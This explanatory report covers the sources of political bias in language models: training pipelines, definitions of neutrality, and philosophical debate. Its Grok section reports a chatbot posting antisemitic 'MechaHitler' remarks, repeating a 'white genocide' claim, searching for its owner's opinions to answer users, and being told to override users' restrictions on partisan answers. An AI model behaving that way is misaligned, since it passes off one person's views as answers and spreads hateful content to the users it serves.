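# Where bias in language models comes from, and whether it can be defined neutrally

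## How people shape a language model, and what is meant by calling it biased

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer questions instead of just continuing a passage. They usually run behind filters that block some requests.

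People ask chatbots about illnesses, contracts and elections. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible British voters may have used one to inform their vote. People have since complained that the answers favour one group, party or country, and governments have taken up these complaints. In July 2025 the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for all government contractors, and according to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), AI companies have reacted by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. But an answer can only be called biased relative to some standard, and most of the disagreement is about which standard to use.

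### From web pages to a chatbot

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, released the data and code for its model Olmo 3, and the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of its training. Most companies keep these details private, so Olmo 3 is a good model to follow from start to finish. Commercial models are much larger and differ in many details, but they go through broadly the same stages.

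Building a language model starts with collecting text. The Olmo team took 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the public web, and ended up with 252.6 billion documents. It added academic papers, which its own crawler gathered only where site owners permitted this and there was no paywall. These reasonable rules favour people who publish a lot openly over people who write little, write in private, or sell what they write.

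The team then discarded most of this material. It removed web addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages in which a classifier (a small program that sorts items into categories) found no English. This reduced the collection by 84.6%, and deleting duplicates removed three quarters of what remained. The English-only rule alone does much to determine whose public debates are in the training data in the original language and whose appear only through foreign reporting.

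A further classifier scored the surviving pages for quality, measured by their likeness to a set of approved samples. These included ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from the discussion site Reddit, and several sets of conversations with chatbots. A sample of ordinary web text served as the bad example. The team sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality and repeated the best ones. One curve that Ettinger and colleagues give as an illustration drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times. To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and looked for the mixture with the best predicted test results, which contained far more science and software than the web does. This process favors prose that resembles a patient answer to a beginner's question. It probably puts a parish newsletter or a strike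 leaflet at a disadvantage, possibly without anyone intending it.

Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing power. The program shows the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the real one slightly more likely. Olmo 3 processed up to 5.9 trillion fragments. People make few choices during pretraining, but they have already chosen its goal, which is to predict what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. The model therefore comes to favor common opinions and phrases over rare ones. A shorter run followed on 100 billion selected fragments, for which people again made more specific choices. For example, some of the material was quiz questions that another model had written from Reddit threads, taken from forums the team considered academically relevant.

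The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, beginning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to sample requests. The team assembled about 2.15 million samples for the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3. Many of the answers came from other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and this can carry habits from one company's model into another's product. Samples about dangerous requests teach the model when to refuse, so whoever compiles them also decides what counts as dangerous. One filter was openly political. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, the team removed samples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". Readers will disagree about whether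 this removed a bias or added one, but in either case someone had to decide which political values to exclude.

Training on preferences refines the assistant further. In the older method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' preferences, including political ones, therefore shape the assistant directly. The Olmo team used direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model. For each pair, training makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable than it was before this training. The team also selected the preferred answers without human raters. In many pairs, the chosen answer came from a large Chinese model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, assuming that the larger model answers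 better. In others, GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

In a last round, automatic checks marked the model's mathematics and code, and yet another model graded its conversation. The instructions to this grader ask for an "impartial judge" who is "as objective as possible", and they list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and creativity among the things to consider. They do not explain what impartiality would mean in an answer about abortion or tariffs. (When Ceron and colleagues sampled training sets from several of these stages, they found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all of them, but which stage does most to shape the finished model is a separate question.)

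Companies that sell chatbots also give them written rules. They train the model on guidelines for its behaviour, and they put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see, before each conversation. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic, whose system prompts have told its models to avoid subjective political questions. Such an instruction favours whichever side benefits when a question is treated as subjective, and a developer can change it quickly, without retraining the model.

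The finished product also includes a moderation classifier, a separate model that labels the user's request or the draft answer as allowed or not. OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard are examples. People choose the classifier's categories and the confidence threshold for blocking. If it blocks jokes about one party's leader but allows jokes about the other's, the product leans to one side even if the language model inside it does not.

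### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, a method's bias is the average of its results minus the true value, so errors that cancel out over many results count as noise. In ordinary speech and in law, "bias" more often means unfair treatment of a group, such as worse service for people with foreign names. In politics, it means a lean towards one party, ideology or country. This report calls such a lean a "slant", which leaves open whether there is anything wrong with it. Ceron and colleagues chose the word "stance" for the same reason, because many people take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting.

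A model can easily be biased in one of these senses and not in another. If 85% of nurses in a country are women, a model that says most nurses there are women is correct. If it is asked for the share many times and its answers average 85%, those answers have no statistical bias. But if an employer uses the same model to sort applications for a nursing post, it may rank men lower than equally qualified women because men so seldom appear next to the word "nurse" in its training text. That would be unfair treatment, even though it results from an accurate picture of the profession.

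A model's output can also be inaccurate without causing anyone to be treated worse. For example, a developer might train the model to make half the nurses in its stories men, which, taken as an estimate of the workforce, would be 35 percentage points too high. A model can also be politically slanted even if every figure it cites is correct. Some people attribute the fact that most nurses are women to discrimination and social pressure, while others attribute it to differences in what men and women want. A model that always gives one of these explanations leans towards the people who favour it.

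### Neutrality of aim, of procedure and of effect

If bias is a departure from a standard, one possible standard is neutrality between sides, which also has several meanings. Political philosophers worked out these meanings for governments, but Fisher and colleagues argue that the principles also apply to private developers. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) explains that a state adopts a policy with certain intentions, and that the policy can be expected to have certain effects. One can ask for neutrality in the intentions, the policy itself, or the expected effects.

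A rule has neutrality of aim if its makers did not adopt it to make one side more or less successful. It has neutrality of procedure if it is the same for every side. (This is close to what Patten calls neutrality of treatment. John Rawls, the philosopher whose work gave rise to much of this debate, used "procedural neutrality" differently, to describe a procedure that can be justified without appeal to any moral values.) A rule has neutrality of effect if it leaves no side better or worse off than its rivals, measured from some agreed starting point.

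A ban on insults shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a discussion site uses a classifier to remove insulting messages. Supporters of party A include insults in 200 of every 1,000 messages they write, and supporters of party B in 100 of every 1,000.

Whether the ban is neutral in aim depends on why the owners introduced it. It is neutral if they wanted civil conversation, but not if they chose to ban insults because they knew that A's supporters used more of them, even though the rule might be worded identically in both cases. Outsiders can seldom tell which reason the owners had, and Fisher and colleagues count this among the reasons why nobody can fully verify neutrality. Judging policies by their aim also counts some as neutral that hardly anyone would call neutral. Patten gives the example of a state that establishes an official religion purely to strengthen its own authority, with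 no view on whether the religion is true, so that its aim is neutral between faiths.

Procedure is easier to check. One test is to swap the names of the parties in an insulting message and see whether the classifier still removes it. If it does in every case, the same rule applies to both sides. The test doesn't show whether the owners drew up a fair list of insults, since each side uses different insults and the list may cover one side's more fully than the other's.

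The ban is not neutral in effect, because A's supporters lose twice as many messages. Patten gives a milder example, in which a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. There are enough softball players to get games, but too few cricketers to form a team, even though they have the same right to the field. To equalise the effects of the insult ban, the site would have to allow some of A's insults or delete some of B's polite messages, and either would break neutrality of procedure. Nearly every rule would also fail a requirement of equal effects. Patten observes that even basic liberties make life harder for dull and unpopular ways of living, which would keep more followers if people could not leave.

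Social media companies have faced this problem in practice. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American presidential election. Twitter was substantially more likely to suspend conservative supporters of Donald Trump, but those users had shared more misinformation, and Mosleh and colleagues argue that even unbiased policies could have produced the difference. Their study does not prove that Twitter applied its rules evenly, but it does mean that a count of suspensions cannot prove that Twitter applied them unevenly.

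Real classifiers make mistakes, and this makes "the same rule for every side" ambiguous, because a classifier can treat the sides equally by some measures and unequally by others. Suppose the insult classifier catches 80% of the insults on each side, and 80% of the messages it removes from each side are insults. It removes 200 of A's 1,000 messages, including 40 civil ones, and 100 of B's 1,000, including 20 civil ones. It therefore wrongly deletes 5% of A's 800 civil messages and 2.2% of B's 900, so a civil message from A's side is more than twice as likely to be deleted.

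No adjustment makes all of these rates equal at once. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, give the equation behind this, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of messages that are insults; PPV is the share of removed messages that are insults; FNR is the share of insults the classifier misses; and FPR is the share of civil messages it wrongly removes. If p differs between two groups while PPV and FNR are the same, FPR has to differ too, unless the classifier makes no mistakes. In practice the conflict is often milder. Dai and Xiao cite work on 18 real datasets in which researchers who accepted small inequalities found many models that came close to equality on every measure. Someone still has to decide how much inequality to accept and which inequality to reduce first.

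### Where the views divide

People who write about bias in language models disagree about which of these standards a model should meet. Some hold that a model is biased only when it departs from the facts. Others deny that any neutral definition of bias exists, because every choice of facts, words and rules carries values. A third group, between these two, believes that a fair procedure can come close to neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* takes roughly this position, proposing that an answer is neutral if people on both sides of an issue approve of it. Still others would give up the search for neutrality, have developers disclose how their models lean, and let users choose among many models.

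This dispute is partly about values, which no experiment will settle. But the views also depend on four questions that evidence can inform: whether slant comes from the training data or from the people who tune the model, whether content filters treat speakers and viewpoints alike, whether different tests of political bias agree, and whether a government can set or supply a neutral standard.

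## The view that an accurate model is an unbiased one

The most straightforward standard for a language model is the truth. People who take this view hold that facts are not partisan. If crime fell last year, a model that reports the fall is not favouring the government, even if the government welcomes the report, and a model that plays down the fall to seem balanced is biased. They define bias as anything that moves an answer away from the facts, so they think a developer can remove it by no longer training the model to depart from them.

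The Trump administration and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are the most prominent holders of this view. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, President Trump's 2025 executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy, says that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". Its best example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, an error people can recognize whatever their politics. xAI makes a similar claim for its chatbot, Grok. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company told a federal court it had developed Grok to rely on "only evidence and reason" and to disregard "anything that might distort objective truth".

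One advantage of this view is that anyone can check a model's answers against the factual record without first deciding which groups count as sides or what treatment each side deserves. People who disagree strongly about immigration can usually agree on how many immigrants arrived last year. The view also gives developers a reason to keep a correct answer when one side dislikes it.

### Mistakes and deliberate steering

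Every model makes mistakes, so people who hold this view have to explain which mistakes count as bias. They separate errors caused by the limits of the technology from errors that a developer builds in on purpose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, relied on this distinction in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the proposal targets developers who, for example, secretly train a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts and still advertise it as accurate. It does not target hallucinations, which are false statements that models make up when they lack the relevant knowledge.

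Suppose a model gets the death toll of a war wrong. If it has seen few texts about the war, its guess may be too high or too low, and more training text will probably help. If the developer trained it to give low figures because the true ones embarrass the army, its errors will all be too low, and making the model more capable will only make them more convincing. So the distinction does identify something worth worrying about. In the previous section's terms, it is a demand for neutrality of aim.

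Critics, including the law firm ZwillGen in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), answer that no model is unsteered. A raw model predicts what people tend to write, and it becomes reliable about facts only because developers train it to be. A developer who stopped steering would have something like a base model, which may continue a popular myth as readily as a correct explanation. Chatbots also drift towards flattery because users like it, so training a model to contradict its users both steers it and makes it more accurate.

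Holders of the view can accept all this with little change to their position, by allowing developers to steer models towards the truth and nothing else. The FTC's test fits this reading, since it is whether a company set out "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". But the test works only when one output is clearly better. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford, and no fact makes Ford a better answer than Einstein.

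The distinction is harder to apply to slant that is neither intended nor random. A developer may choose an instruction or dataset for an innocent reason and find that it consistently pushes the answers in one direction. xAI's experience with Grok suggests that this happens easily.

### How xAI changed Grok's instructions

Grok makes a good test because its owner has declared truth to be the aim and has published many of its system prompts. (The company, xAI, now also does business as SpaceXAI.)

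Two early episodes had little to do with accuracy. A prompt instructed Grok 3 to avoid sources that named Musk and Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported fears that xAI could become a "propaganda arm" of the government. In May 2025, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, an employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok repeated the idea publicly until xAI disabled the instruction.

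Musk saw that summer's changes to Grok as a matter of truth. In June a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence in America deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reported that xAI told Grok over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI also told it to assume that some information from the media was biased. When the New York Times asked this version which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok answered that the left was "associated with more violent incidents".

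On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quoted its explanation that an update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted its findings on his blog. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply "just like a human". According to TheBlaze's *Grok issues a formal apology*, the same instructions told Grok to be "truth seeking". None of the lines that xAI blamed mentions Jews or Hitler, but they seem to have led Grok to echo the extremists it was talking to. Willison also noticed that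 the line about offending people was missing from the prompts xAI had published, so outsiders could not have foreseen the problem.

xAI then told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 8 July Grok had answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July it was calling that idea "subjective fluff" and counting two. In another exchange, which WUSF (2025) described, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to fix this by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates, which is one of his own concerns.

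Users also found that the new Grok 4 model searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison, when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, identified xAI as its maker, and searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI added a line to the prompt: "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". If this account is right, nobody had told Grok to agree with Musk. The FTC's distinction fits such a case poorly, because the behaviour was neither deliberate nor a gap in the model's knowledge, yet users received one man's views as the answer to their question. The news site Techdirt took a less charitable view in its article on the discovery, *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

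PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) reports that the Grok 4.1 prompts xAI cited in court in April 2026 still included the wording about political incorrectness, with the condition that such claims be "well substantiated". Under another instruction, if a user tries to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok may ignore the user's restriction and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

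The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive prompts. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025 more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left. A version for businesses that runs without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, and The Decoder concluded from this that the public Grok's slant was a deliberate editorial choice. A defender of xAI could reply that Grok had learned from a slanted press and that the prompts corrected for it. The Times's test cannot settle this because it measured only the direction of the answers. Settling it would require checking whether the new prompts made Grok right more often on questions with known answers.

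The wording of the prompts does count against xAI, though. "Politically incorrect" describes who will take offence at a claim, not how good the evidence for it is, and in American usage the people who take offence are mostly on the left. "Well substantiated" would have been enough, and it would also have covered true claims that annoy conservatives. This small difference in wording matters because, as one expert told PolitiFact, "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

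xAI's own legal argument is also difficult to square with the idea that truth is what remains when a developer stops steering. In its 2026 complaint the company maintained that every choice it makes about Grok, from training data to system prompts, is an editorial judgement that reflects its philosophy and its hierarchy of values. This was an argument for protection under the First Amendment, and a company can consistently put truth at the top of its hierarchy. But it can't also present the result as a model without a hierarchy.

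### Questions that facts do not settle

In March 2026, Attack of the Fanboy reported how four chatbots responded when asked whether President Trump was "right" to authorise a strike. Grok said yes and ChatGPT said no, while Gemini and Claude said the situation was too complex for a yes or no. Fox News quoted Katie Miller, a talk-show host and former government adviser, who concluded that truth-seeking was Grok's "best feature".

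Whether a strike was right depends partly on facts, such as what it destroyed and how many people it killed. It also depends on how much risk to civilians one will accept for the sake of deterrence, which people can disagree about even when they agree on every fact. Grok's "yes" was more decisive than the other answers, but it was no more accurate than ChatGPT's "no". The question about threats to Western civilisation is similar. One can measure fertility rates and, to some extent, the spread of false stories, but ranking them as threats requires deciding what is worth protecting.

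People who hold this view can best defend it by applying the standard of accuracy only to factual claims and asking models to leave value judgements to the user. Trump's order suggests this approach, since it lists ideological neutrality as a principle alongside truthfulness. This seems sensible, but it makes accuracy only part of the standard. A developer also needs one rule for deciding which questions are about values and another for answering them. Grok's two answers about gender show how hard it can be to separate questions of fact from questions of value. People who count two genders usually mean biological sex, and people who count many usually mean identity, so part of the dispute is about what the word should mean. Grok treated it as a matter of fact both times and gave opposite answers.

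### Four true statements about one policy

Purely factual answers can mislead as well, through what they leave out. Suppose that 20,000 people in a city earn $12 an hour, and the city raises its minimum wage to $15. A year later, 19,000 of them work the same hours at the new wage, and 1,000 have lost their jobs because of it. All of these statements are then true:

- Nineteen out of twenty low-paid workers got a 25% raise.
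- Employers pay this group about 19% more in total than they did before.
- A thousand people lost their jobs.
- Of the people who lost their jobs, 600 were under the age of 20. (Suppose this too.)

If a user asks whether the policy worked, a model can make it look like a success by giving only the first two statements, or like a failure by giving only the last two. A fact-checker would find no errors in either answer.

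Someone who holds the accuracy view can reply that a half-truth is a kind of inaccuracy. A reader who hears only about the lost jobs will probably conclude, wrongly, that low-paid workers as a group now earn less. On a strict version of the view, one would judge an answer by what readers believe after reading it, including what they infer. This is a good reply, and it rules out the crudest selections, but a developer still has to decide how much to include. Even an answer with all four statements omits the effect on prices, on small shops and on workers in the next town. Which omissions matter depends on what the reader cares about, and more statistics can't settle whether nineteen raises are worth one lost job. A person who mainly wants the poor to have more money will look at total pay, while someone who thinks a first job matters more than a raise will look at the teenagers.

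Grok's answers about political violence may be a real example. Its earlier answer was about how deadly the violence was, and its later answer was about how many incidents there were, so both could be true. A model can change which side looks worse just by switching measures.

### Training a model on facts alone

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether teaching a model plain facts leaves its politics unchanged. The study used reward models, which score answers during post-training. The researchers took base models of three sizes and trained each to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: one from Wikipedia, one about science, one of questions that tend to draw false answers from models, and one of 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote. Political material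 made up about 2% of the third dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed it before training.

They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-leaning statements received the higher average score. The lean was usually stronger in larger models, and it varied by topic. The left-leaning statements scored especially well on labour unions and renewable energy, but the right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

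Fulay and colleagues tested whether style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model might penalize those words instead of the falsehood. To check this, they trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the obvious truths and falsehoods, so style may well explain the lean there. On the other three collections, its results did not match those of the reward models, and the cause remained unknown.

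Many political statements, such as "taxes should be lower", are neither true nor false, so a high score for them cannot be a measure of truth, and the scores don't show that the left is correct about most things. The reward models may have learned to recognise something that accompanies truth in the training sets, perhaps a textbook tone, and then given high scores to political statements that share it. The test itself may have favoured one side, since GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and could have made one side's more persuasive. The reward models were also small by today's standards, the largest having 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so a current chatbot may not show the same lean.

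People who equate accuracy with lack of bias could object that the collections of facts were slanted. This is plausible for facts from Wikipedia or other chatbots. It is less plausible for the science collection after the researchers removed items on subjects like climate change, since it is hard to see how a fact about boiling points could favour a party. A better objection is that the base models had already picked up political associations in pretraining, and training on facts brought them out. This may be right, but it would mean that a developer can aim only at truth, remove nearly all political content, and still end up with a model that leans politically.

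### When one rule penalises one side more

People who hold this view also argue that a lean is no defect if the facts favour one side. Research on social media supports them on this point, though many of them dislike the direction of the result. Mosleh and colleagues, whose study of Twitter suspensions appeared in the previous section, argued that even a neutral rule against misinformation can fall more heavily on one side. In their sample, supporters of Donald Trump were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as supporters of Joe Biden, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*.

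Mosleh and colleagues looked at how ordinary people, including panels made up only of Republicans, rated the trustworthiness of news sites. This addresses the objection that somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation, and that fact-checkers and academics lean left. Trump's supporters still shared more links to low-rated sites, so a rule against sharing untrustworthy sites would have penalised conservatives more even if Republicans alone had drawn up the list. The researchers found similar patterns in data from 16 countries.

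A rating for a whole site is a rough guide to any single post on it. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examines individual posts through Community Notes, a scheme in which users of X attach corrections to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if users who normally disagree with each other both rate it as helpful, so one side cannot get a correction published by itself. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 60% of the notes that users proposed were on posts by Republicans. Among published notes, the share was 70%, or 2.3 times as many as for Democrats. If hostile Democrats had been proposing bad notes, the agreement requirement should have removed many of them and lowered the share. The gap also wasn't due to Republicans posting more, since Democrats wrote more posts in a random sample.

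This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that slanted fact-checkers produce the whole difference. It isn't conclusive, because volunteers choose which posts to examine, and people who usually disagree can still share a mistaken belief. It also concerns people on social media, not language models. But a similar result seems likely if a developer tells a chatbot to avoid unreliable news sites or removes them from the training data. Even if the rule were accurate and the same for everyone, it would exclude one side's outlets more often.

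Anyone who holds the accuracy view consistently has to accept uneven results, whichever group they disfavor. The FTC objects to Colorado's law on AI discrimination partly because developers might distort accurate answers to avoid statistically uneven results between groups. If uneven results don't prove bias against women or ethnic minorities, they don't prove bias against conservatives either. Yet JD Vance, now the vice president, attributed the gap in social media penalties to political bias, as Reason noted when discussing the Twitter study.

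Uneven results can still be a sign of inaccuracy. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition, which worked well on white men and much worse on women and people with darker skin. Suppose that 90 of every 100 test photographs show white men, and that a system identifies 99% of them correctly but only 70% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still 96%. A developer who trains it on more varied faces to reduce the gap is making it more accurate, even if the motive is fairness.

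### False balance

The accuracy view is most persuasive as a warning against false balance, which means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Suppose a developer notices that a model scores left-leaning statements about the climate more highly than right-leaning ones, and trains it until both score the same. This may be reasonable if the statements are about what the government should do, but if one of them denies that human emissions are warming the planet, the developer has taught the model an error to make it look neutral. Similarly, X could equalise its corrections of Republican and Democratic posts only by leaving some misleading Republican posts alone or attaching notes to accurate Democratic ones.

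A model can avoid false balance by describing how strong the evidence is. It can state plainly that emissions are warming the planet, report that economists disagree about how many jobs a moderate minimum wage eliminates, and leave open whether the policy is worth those losses. Trump's order similarly requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This works well as long as people agree on which information is reliable. Musk considers much of the mainstream press slanted, and his critics think the same of the sources he prefers. Both could condemn false balance and still disagree about whether a particular answer showed it.

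## The view that no neutral definition of bias exists

Someone who judges models by their accuracy still has to decide which sources are reliable, which questions are about facts and which omissions matter. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can make these decisions neutrally, and some conclude that developers have no neutral definition of bias to work from. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, a survey of part of this debate, describes the ideal of value-free machine learning as already "dead and buried".

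Several arguments support this view, but they prove different things. Some show that a particular kind of neutrality cannot exist. Others show only that anyone who calls a model biased must say what they are comparing it with, which people who believe in neutral standards can accept.

### Bias as departure from a standard

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he applies this definition to objects as well as people. A biased coin departs from the equal chances of a fair one, and a biased referee departs from impartiality. A referee who makes wrong calls at random against both teams is incompetent but unbiased, because his errors follow no pattern.

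Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use almost the same definition and add that the right standard often depends on what a system is for. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned only from driving in Pittsburgh. The car is biased if its makers intend it for the whole United States, because it has learned Pittsburgh's driving habits as if they applied everywhere, but it may have no bias if they intend it only for Pittsburgh. They also say that developers of a program for allocating healthcare might deliberately train it on unrepresentative data to avoid perpetuating an unjust pattern of care.

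An accusation of bias is therefore incomplete without a standard, and people who don't state theirs can easily misunderstand each other. This happened with Grok. The New York Times compared its answers with its earlier ones, while Musk compared them with what he believes to be true.

The choice of standard isn't arbitrary just because bias is relative to one. Speed is also relative, but speed limits can be enforced because everyone knows that they mean speed relative to the road. In the Pittsburgh case, the car's purpose determines the standard, and nobody would defend using the Pittsburgh standard for a car sold in Texas. Kelly isn't a relativist either. As the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson explains in *Varieties of Bias* (2024), he counts only departures from genuine norms as bias, so people can't escape the charge by adopting a more convenient norm. She adds that his account helps explain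 why such charges seldom persuade anyone. People check their conduct against their own norms, find that they comply, and conclude that the other side must be biased.

The definition also seems too broad. The Notre Dame review gives the example of a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and always penalises the attacking player when the defender is at fault, equally often for both teams. His mistakes are systematic, so he is biased under Kelly's definition, but most people would call him merely wrong. Similarly, a model that miscalculated every percentage in the same way, regardless of which party the figure made look bad, would be unreliable but not politically biased.

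The missing element seems to be favouritism, and Kelly connects many cases of bias to the rule that one should treat like cases alike. But it can be hard to decide which cases are alike. A university that admits stronger applicants over weaker ones treats them differently, but for a relevant reason. Whether a model should treat requests for speeches for and against immigration alike depends on whether the requests differ in any way that matters, and people on the two sides may disagree about that. Equal treatment can also be bad treatment. In an example from the Notre Dame review, a football player joked that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated everyone the same, "just like dogs".

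One must also choose whether to apply the standard to a process or to its result. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a city that happens to be perfectly representative of the United States. Judging the whole country by one city is a biased method, but in this case the result would be unbiased. Similarly, a developer who takes all of a model's political training text from a single newspaper might get balanced answers by luck. Critics could reasonably object to the method while finding no fault in the answers.

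### Why no program can learn without a bias

A more ambitious argument comes from machine learning. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell showed that a program with no prior preference among possible rules cannot generalise from its examples to new cases. He called such preferences biases, and researchers still call them a program's "inductive bias".

A very small moderation filter shows why. Suppose the filter records only two things about a message: whether it contains a slur, and whether it names a person. There are then four kinds of message. A rule must label each kind as abusive or fine, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. A human moderator has labelled three of the four kinds, and only two of the 16 rules fit all three labels:

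| Kind of message | Moderator's label | Rule 1: any slur is abusive | Rule 2: a slur is abusive if the message names a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur, names a person | Abusive | Abusive | Abusive |
| No slur, names a person | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| No slur, names nobody | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| Slur, names nobody | None yet | Abusive | Fine |

The two rules give different results for the one kind of message that the moderator has not labelled, and nothing in the labels supports one rule over the other. A program that selects the shorter rule will pick Rule 1, and a program that selects the rule that removes the least will pick Rule 2. A program with no basis for selecting a rule cannot classify the message. Johnson compares such a program to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical example that starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to choose either.

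More data does not remove the problem. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 kinds of message, so after a moderator has labelled a million kinds, 48,576 are left. Any combination of labels for these still fits the data, so exactly half of the rules that fit the data label any given remaining kind abusive. *Limitations*, a section of an AI textbook, explains that the best a program can do without further assumptions is memorise its examples. Learning works in practice because the world is not random, and some rules are far more likely than others.

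This is an impossibility proof, and it applies to language models because they constantly have to continue passages that are not in their training text. But it concerns a different kind of bias from the one people complain about. A preference for short rules, for example, does not refer to any party, sex or country. Johnson gives the example of human sight, which interprets shading by assuming that light comes from above. This assumption is a bias in Mitchell's sense, and it helps people see correctly because the sun is overhead.

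An inductive bias can still affect people unequally. If the people who write slurs without naming anyone are mostly targets of abuse describing what others have called them, Rule 1 will delete the victims' messages. Knowing whether this is the case requires finding out who writes such messages, which Mitchell's argument doesn't address. It shows that a developer must make some assumption, but not whether that assumption helps or harms anyone's politics.

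### Whether assumptions must carry social values

Several philosophers have tried to close this gap by arguing that the assumptions themselves depend on social or political values. Johnson makes this case in detail in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, starting with what the philosopher Louise Antony calls "Dragnet objectivity", after the television detective who wanted "just the facts". Facts alone never determine a prediction, so scientists and engineers also rely on general virtues such as simplicity, breadth and consistency with accepted theories. Defenders of value-free science reply that these virtues serve only the search for truth.

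Johnson, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, doubts that one can separate such virtues from social values. One of her examples is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. The single dose was simpler because the researchers who set it had treated the male body as the standard.

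The example is a good warning, but it doesn't quite show that simplicity is a political value. Someone who equates bias with inaccuracy would say that the dose was wrong for women and that measurement eventually revealed the error. Values probably help explain why nobody looked for two decades.

Sterkenburg gives a more general reply in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft paper from December 2025. He agrees with Johnson that learning requires assumptions, but argues that engineers often have good factual reasons for theirs. His example is a program from 1989 that read handwritten digits. Its designers assumed that a digit is still the same digit when it moves slightly across the page, and built this into the network because it is true. Preferring simple models can also have a mathematical justification, because a program that considers fewer rules is less likely to find one that fits its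 training examples by luck and fails on new ones.

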